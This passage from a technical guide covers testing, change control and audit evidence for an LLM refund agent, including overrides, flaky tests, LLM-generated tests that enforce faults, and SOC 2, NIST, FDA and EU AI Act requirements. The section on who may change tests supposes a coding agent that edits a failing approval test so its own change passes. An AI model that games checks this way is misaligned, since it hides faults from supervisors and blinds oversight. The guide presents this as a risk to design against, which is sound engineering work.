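reason:     reply omits the apology; the release fixes double emails
author:     R. Diaz
approver:   M. Chen
expires:    October 21, 2026
```

After the expiry date, the failed test blocks releases again. Without a date, an override for a temporary problem can last for years. The approval and denial tests shouldn't allow overrides at all, because a failure there means money can leave the shop without permission. If such a test is wrong, its owner can correct it in a separate change.

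In an emergency, anyone on duty should be able to turn off refunds immediately, without tests or a second person's approval, because this only takes power away from the agent. Staff then have to pay the approved refunds by hand. A change that gives the agent new instructions or more power should still pass the function checks and scripted runs, which take 21 seconds in the refund agent's suite. The live runs take only five minutes, but if the team postpones them, it should finish them and the ordinary review by the next working day. Otherwise, the emergency version should expire.

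A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version. Many build systems can rerun a failed test and accept a later pass. That is dangerous for an invariant, because the failure may come from a real fault that depends on timing. Suppose a fault causes an early payment in one run out of ten:

```
block only if three attempts all fail:     0.1^3       =  0.1% chance of catching it
run 30 times and block on any failure:     1 - 0.9^30  =  96% chance of catching it
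```

A scripted test should give the same result every time, so the team should treat a single failure as a fault until it finds another cause. If the test harness caused the failure, the team can suspend the test with the same kind of dated override, as long as another test covers the rule in the meantime.

### Scheduled runs

A shop that used Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could have received worse answers without changing anything. The model's name stayed the same, so the shop's fingerprint did too. Only scheduled tests or checks on production traffic could have shown the difference.

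A nightly pass through the 20 old complaints costs $0.62, or about $19 a month. It would have been unlikely to catch the routing fault on any one night. If each conversation had a 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, there was a 15% chance that at least one of the 20 would do so on a given night, and even then the answer might have been correct. Combining thirty nights gives the team 600 runs, enough to detect a drop from 90% to about 84% against the previous month.

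Checks on production traffic cover every complaint and need no extra model calls. The shop can count blocked tool calls, replies in an unexpected alphabet and the cost per run. According to InfoQ, Claude Code user Stella Laurenzo did a similar analysis in 2026 of 6,852 session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent's behaviour had shifted.

If the results get worse while the fingerprint stays the same, the cause is probably outside the shop's configuration, though it could also be chance. There is no submitted change to block, so the team has to decide in advance how to respond. It could turn off refunds as soon as an invariant breaks, and run a larger test if the quality score drops, then perhaps switch to another model.

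### Who may change the tests

Suppose a coding agent has to raise the refund agent's step limit. By mistake, it also changes the approval threshold from $100 to $1,000, and the `approval_threshold` test fails. The quickest way to make the build pass is to edit the test. If the agent can edit both the threshold and the test in one change, the required check passes and the supervisor no longer sees the $140 refund.

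The author can do harm even by adding tests. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put deliberate faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. It had up to six attempts to produce a test that passed and covered the changed lines. The researchers ran each test on both versions.

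| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests in the first row require the faulty behavior. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be `assert needs_approval(issue_refund(order=5512, amount=140)) == False`, which a model wrote from code with the wrong threshold. This test passes until someone corrects the threshold, then fails and blocks the correction.

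Tests that enforce a fault rarely stop doing so. When Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through later changes to each project, between 83% and 91% still enforced the fault at the end. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The researchers put the fault back into each later version, so the result shows how long the tests stay wrong but gives little information about how long real faults survive.

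The procedure explains part of the gap between the first two rows. These tools keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given, so they discard the tests that would reveal a fault in it. The researchers kept some failed attempts to count such tests. They also used artificial faults and one small model, and didn't compare the results with tests written by a separate author.

The study therefore supports separation only indirectly. It gives evidence that expected results shouldn't come from the code under test, but a second author who reads only that code could make the same mistake. The written rule is a better source for them. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that expected results based on a written description improved fault detection, but not enough to make model-written tests reliable.

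For the refund agent, the person responsible for the refund rules should own the invariant tests, the baseline, the list of deliberate faults and the settings that start the suite. The build system should take these from the last approved version, so that edits in the author's copy don't affect the verdict. Developers and coding agents can propose new tests, but the owner checks the expected values against the shop's rules.

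Some code changes also require test changes. If a developer renames `issue_refund` to `refund_order`, the old tests can't find the tool. The owner can first update the tests to accept either name, then confirm that the new suite passes on the current agent and still catches every deliberate fault on the list. The developer then renames the tool in a second change.

A coding agent must not have access to the owner's account, or it could approve its own edits. A second model can help with the review. When Anthropic tried its review tool on the changes behind the March 2026 fault, Opus 4.7 found the fault once it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. A test on one known fault is too little evidence to let a model approve changes to the approval tests on its own.

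## Evidence for auditors: SOC 2, NIST, the FDA and the EU AI Act

Suppose the shop starts selling its refund agent as a service to other shops. These customers would be letting the agent spend their money, and they can't watch the release tool run. They may ask for a report by an independent auditor, who has to find out whether every change went through the tests.

### How an auditor tests a control

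A control is a procedure that a company follows to prevent or catch a particular problem. The shop might describe its main one like this:

> Before release, every change to the refund agent's prompt, model, tools, routing rules, limits or code passes the test suite, and someone other than its author approves it.

Design effectiveness means that the control would prevent the problem if everyone followed it. Auditors usually check this by following one change from request to release. If the suite runs only when someone edits the prompt file, but staff can also edit the routing rules on an admin page, the design has a gap even if every run has passed.

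Operating effectiveness means that the control worked throughout the period under review, often six or twelve months. The auditor samples changes from that period and looks for proof that the suite ran and passed on each one, and that someone approved the result before the release. If a developer switched off the required check for two weeks in July, the control was well designed but didn't operate throughout the period. Auditors call this a deviation. A single deviation doesn't necessarily spoil the report, but the auditor has to find out why it happened and whether another control caught the problem.

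A written policy or a screenshot of the settings is weak evidence because a gateway can log its decisions without enforcing them. A better test is to submit a change that removes the approval check in a copy of production and see whether the release tool blocks it.

### Four sets of rules

Four sets of rules deal with changes to software or AI systems, and they bind different organisations.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Do they apply to the refund agent? |
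|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Companies that agree to an audit, usually because customers want one | If its customers ask |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and cloud services that sell to them | Only if an agency uses it |
| FDA rules on planned changes | Makers of medical devices that contain AI | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of AI systems for certain sensitive purposes or in regulated products | Probably not |

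SOC 2, NIST, the FDA and the EU AI Act require a company to test or assess its changes. They let the company choose the tests, and none of them prescribes an invariant test suite.

### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report describes an auditor's findings about a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. If the shop got a Type 1 report the day after installing the suite, its customers couldn't tell from the report whether the developers use the suite.

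A senior committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed the SOC 2 criteria and put them out for public comment, according to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). Criterion CC8.1, as quoted in Kirkpatrick's *SOC 2 Academy* (2019), lists the steps a company takes when it changes its infrastructure, data, software or procedures, including authorizing, documenting, testing and approving the change.

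The criterion doesn't specify how many tests are enough or what they should check. A company that tried three refunds by hand before each release could claim that it tests its changes, and the auditor would have to judge whether those tests suit the risk. Customers should therefore read the report's description of the control as well as the auditor's conclusion.

### NIST SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires different parts of it for different classes of service. Of the classes B, C and D, D has the most requirements. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* gives the text of the controls on changes, which in shortened form are:

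| Control | Requirement | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | Decide which types of change to control, then review, approve and document them and keep records | C, D |
| CM-3(2) | Test, validate and document changes before finishing their implementation | C, D |
| CM-3(7) | Check at chosen times whether unauthorized changes have occurred | none |
| CM-4 | Before a change, analyse its possible effects on security and privacy | B, C, D |
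| CM-4(1) | Do this analysis in a separate test environment | D |
| CM-4(2) | After a change, verify that the affected controls still work as intended | C, D |
| CM-5(4) | Require two people to authorize chosen changes | none |

CM-4(2) is the closest match to an invariant test suite. It requires someone to verify that the approval gate still works after a developer edits the routing rules, and the scripted runs do this in 20 seconds. But CM-4(2) covers only security and privacy requirements, so the organisation would first have to count "no large refund without approval" as one of them.

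CM-3 has a larger gap, because the organisation decides which types of change to control. If the organisation leaves prompts off its list of controlled changes, a developer can edit the refund agent's prompt without review and still comply. An auditor should therefore compare the list with everything that can change the agent's behaviour.

NIST includes unscheduled and unauthorized changes in change control in its explanation of CM-3, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* reproduces. CM-3(7) calls for a periodic search for unauthorized changes, which would be a good way to find an edit like the one at xAI, but no FedRAMP class requires it. For CM-4, Open Security Architecture quotes NIST's advice to study the system's design documents and work out how a change might affect existing controls. For the refund agent, this means asking which tests a change could break.

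Each agency also writes its own version of these rules. For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standards* (2025) apply CM-4 at every impact level but CM-3 only to moderate- or high-impact systems.

NIST has also begun to adapt the catalogue to AI. In August 2025, it proposed overlays, including ones for single agents and groups of agents. An overlay is a selection of these controls adjusted for a particular kind of system. It could add requirements specific to agents, so teams that work under SP 800-53 should check the latest drafts before an audit.

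### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review the tests for a change to a medical device before the change exists. Normally, the maker needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This would mean repeated reviews for software that the maker expects to improve every few months. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new review.

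The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results that each change has to achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, which also explains how the tests keep the device safe.

Suppose a program marks possible fractures on X-rays, and its maker plans to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol could require the retrained program to find at least 92% of the fractures in a test set. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA recommends that test images generally come from several sites and stay separate from the images used for training. If the retrained program finds 93%, the maker can release it and document the result. If it finds 91%, the maker can keep the old version,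 because skipping a planned change doesn't violate the plan.

Releasing the 91% version would be a deviation from the plan. According to the FDA, a deviation generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", which are legal terms for products that nobody may sell, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. The guidance isn't binding, but the underlying law is. The shop could not override a failed live test with a colleague's approval, as it does now, unless the authorized plan allowed it.

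The shop can borrow this idea even though its refund agent isn't a medical device. Before trying a new model, it can write down how many of the 20 old complaints the model must resolve and which failures would rule it out. An auditor can then check that nobody lowered the standard after seeing the results. The FDA also recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes, the test methods and the required performance. A similar summary would be useful to the shop's customers too.

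### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk systems. An agent that refunds broken kettles would not normally be high-risk, but one that decides who can buy a kettle on credit might be.

For high-risk systems, the Act has these requirements on the matters that an invariant test suite covers:

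- Testing: the provider tests the system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds set in advance.
- Logs: the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Human oversight: the people in charge can disregard or reverse the system's output, and can stop it.
- Substantial modification: if a later change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it, the provider has to repeat the assessment.

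The Act's thresholds suit the live runs, where the shop measures how often the model makes a mistake. The requirement for human oversight is broader than an approval gate. A supervisor who can approve or reject each refund may still lack the information to judge it, and a test of the gate wouldn't reveal this. The rule on modifications resembles the FDA's plan because it allows a system that keeps learning after release to change in ways the provider described and assessed at the start.

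None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for those in products already covered by EU safety laws. One reason was that the technical standards that will explain how to comply are late, so providers don't yet know in detail what tests to run.

Systems already on the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applications, and switches it to a new model in February 2028. If this counts as a significant design change, the company has to meet all the high-risk requirements, including the formal assessment. It isn't obvious whether a new model or a rewritten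 prompt counts. A dated record of every configuration would at least show what changed and when.

### The evidence record

The suite's result for each change goes into an evidence record. For the release that went out with a clumsy reply in one of the 20 old complaints, it could look like this:

```
{
  "change":     "CR-2117",
  "config":     "9f3a...",
  "suite":      "4.2, 7c1e...",
  "started":    "2026-09-23 09:12:07 UTC",
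  "finished":   "2026-09-23 09:17:28 UTC",
  "results": {
      "approval":        "58 of 58",
      "schema":          "44 of 44",
      "denial":          "62 of 62",
      "budget":          "36 of 36",
      "past_complaints": "19 of 20" },
  "traces":     "e04b...",
  "author":     "R. Diaz",
  "approver":   "M. Chen, 2026-09-23 10:02:51 UTC",
  "exceptions": ["past_complaints, case 14, until 2026-10-21"],
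  "previous":   "51bd...",
  "signature":  "..."
}
```

Each field lets the auditor check something specific.

| Field | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Change number | The request exists and gives a reason for the change |
| Configuration fingerprint | The tested version is the one in production |
| Suite version | The tests came from the approved suite, and the auditor can run the same ones again |
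| Results per invariant | Each rule had tests, and they passed |
| Traces | The recorded runs support the results |
| Author and approver | Two different people were involved |
| Exceptions | Someone allowed each failure, for a limited time |
| Times | The tests and the approval came before the release |
| Previous record | Nobody has removed a record in between |
| Signature | Nobody has edited the record |

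The results include the number of cases, so that a run that skipped all 62 denial tests can't look like a pass.

The January 2026 preprint *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* makes a similar proposal for fields such as healthcare. It recommends linking test results to the model configuration, prompt templates and environment, so that a company can later explain how it tested a feature at a given time. It also advises companies to decide beforehand which results block a release, because otherwise even good tests may change nothing. Finally, it recommends logs detailed enough to investigate an incident without exposing protected data.

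The framework draws on experience with an assistant in clinical research software, but nobody has yet evaluated it across several companies, and it sets no thresholds of its own. It suggests allowing small prompt edits to go out after only part of the suite has run, which looks risky for an agent because a short instruction about reply length made Claude Code measurably worse in April 2026. An auditor would also need a precise definition of "small".

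### Signing and storage

A signature lets the auditor detect edits to a record:

1. The release tool computes a fingerprint of the finished record.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a private key that nobody else can use.
3. The auditor computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If someone later changes "19 of 20" to "20 of 20", the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. The signature doesn't prove that the result was true when the tool signed it, because a broken suite can produce a false pass that the tool then signs. Developers who can use the private key can also sign any result they like.

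Deleting a whole record leaves all the other signatures valid, so each record contains the fingerprint of the one before it. If someone removes a record from the middle, the next one refers to a missing record. Removing the latest record leaves no such trace, so the shop should regularly send the newest fingerprint to someone outside the team, such as the auditor. Doing so also makes it hard to backdate a record.

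The storage should let the release tool add records, let the auditor read them, and let nobody change or delete them before a set date. Whoever administers the storage shouldn't be able to release changes to the agent. Later information must go into a new record. After an emergency fix, for example, the results of the postponed live runs go into a second record that refers to the first.

The traces are better stored separately, with only their fingerprint in the record. The shop can then delete traces that contain personal data when it no longer needs them, and the signature on the record stays valid. After that, the auditor can still see that the traces existed but can no longer check the results against them.

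How long a company must keep the records depends on which rules apply. CM-3 lets the organisation choose the period, and FedRAMP doesn't set one. For SOC 2, the company must keep the records at least until the auditor has finished with the period they cover. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation, including signed test reports, for ten years. The refund agent's records are small, so the shop could keep them until the customer can no longer dispute the refund or the audit ends, whichever is later.

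Companies also need to be able to turn off automatic deletion, because the EU's AI Office can now order them to retain any data and documents the office needs to assess compliance. This power applies to the AI systems that the office supervises directly.

### An audit of 140 changes

Suppose the audit covers April to September 2026, when the shop made 140 changes to the agent. The auditor picks 25 of them at random and checks their records against the control.

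| Changes | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 23 ordinary changes | The suite passed and a second person approved, both before the release |
| One emergency fix | The function checks and scripted runs passed before the release on Saturday, August 15, and the live runs and review followed on Monday |
| One overridden failure | Case 14 of `past_complaints` failed, and M. Chen allowed the release until October 21 |

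The last two followed the shop's own procedures but still break the control as the shop described it, which requires every change to pass the suite and get approval before release. The auditor would have to report both as deviations. The shop should have included its emergency and override rules in the description. The auditor could then have checked each case against those rules, for instance that the review came by the next working day and that the override didn't cover an approval or denial test.

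The sample could also miss a more serious problem. Suppose seven of the 140 changes bypassed the suite. The auditor misses all seven if they are among the 115 changes outside the sample:

```
115/140 × 114/139 × 113/138 × 112/137 × 111/136 × 110/135 × 109/134  =  0.244
```

The chance of this is about 24%. Larger samples help, but rare bypasses remain hard to find:

| Changes that bypassed the suite | Missed by a sample of 25 | Missed by a sample of 40 | Missed by a sample of 60 |
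|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 71% | 57% |
| 3 | 55% | 36% | 18% |
| 7 | 24% | 9% | 2% |

Even if 14 changes had bypassed the suite, a tenth of the total, a sample of 25 would still miss them all 5% of the time. Auditors work with samples because reading 140 sets of emails, tickets and screenshots takes too long. If the records are machine-readable, a program can compare all of them with the deployment log:

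```
for release in deployment_log:
    record = records.get(release.config)
    if record is None:
        report(release, "no evidence record")
    elif not valid_signature(record):
        report(release, "record altered")
    elif record.approved_at > release.time:
        report(release, "approved after release")
    elif record.failures - record.exceptions:
        report(release, "failure without an override")
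```

This finds all seven bypasses and the emergency fix, which a person can then review. It also shows how often the shop uses its special procedures. If 40 of the 140 changes were emergency fixes, the ordinary control would protect customers much less than its description suggests.

The comparison depends on a complete list of releases. A list built from the shop's change requests omits any change made without a request, and the auditor can't find that change by checking either a sample or the whole list. The release tool's log also misses edits made directly to the live prompt. The auditor can instead build the list from the configuration fingerprints in the production traces. An edit that lasted only an hour would still be on the list if the agent handled a complaint during that hour.

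The auditor can use the time saved to check whether the records are true. The auditor could rebuild three of the old configurations and run the stored version of the suite on each. The scripted runs should match the recorded results.

### What a passing suite proves

A company that shows its customers a "green" test suite, meaning one whose tests all pass, gives them only limited evidence that its agent is safe. A pass shows that the stated rules held in the situations the suite tested. If the team has also shown that the tests fail when someone removes a guard, a pass is good evidence that the guard is in place.

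| Claim about the refund agent | What the passing suite contributes |
|---|---|
| A $140 refund waits for approval on the three tested routes | Strong evidence |
| No refund above $100 can go out without approval | Evidence for the tested routes, none for a tool that nobody thought to test |
| The model rarely proposes a refund it shouldn't | Weak evidence, since 20 clean live runs are compatible with a rate of 13.9% |
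| $100 is a sensible limit for refunds without approval | None |

The auditor's report doesn't fill these gaps. Suppose all 140 changes passed the suite and had approval, and the auditor found no deviations. Every version could still have split a $140 refund into two payments of $70, because the original approval rule allows it. The auditor checked only whether the shop followed its procedure for changes.

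A customer needs to know why the shop chose its rules to judge the rules themselves. The third part of the FDA's plan, the assessment of benefits and risks, is a useful model. For each invariant, the shop could describe the harm it should prevent, the tests that cover it and the routes to that harm that the tests don't cover. A customer who reads that nobody has tested split refunds can ask for a refund limit per order before signing.

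Evidence from production can also reveal routes that the tests left out. At 2,000 large refunds a month, the agent would have made about 12,000 in the six months of the audit. The auditor can get a list of all payments directly from the payment provider and match it with the approval system's records. A large refund without a matching approval is a violation, whichever route it took. The auditor can also find the pairs of $70 refunds by adding up the payments for each order.
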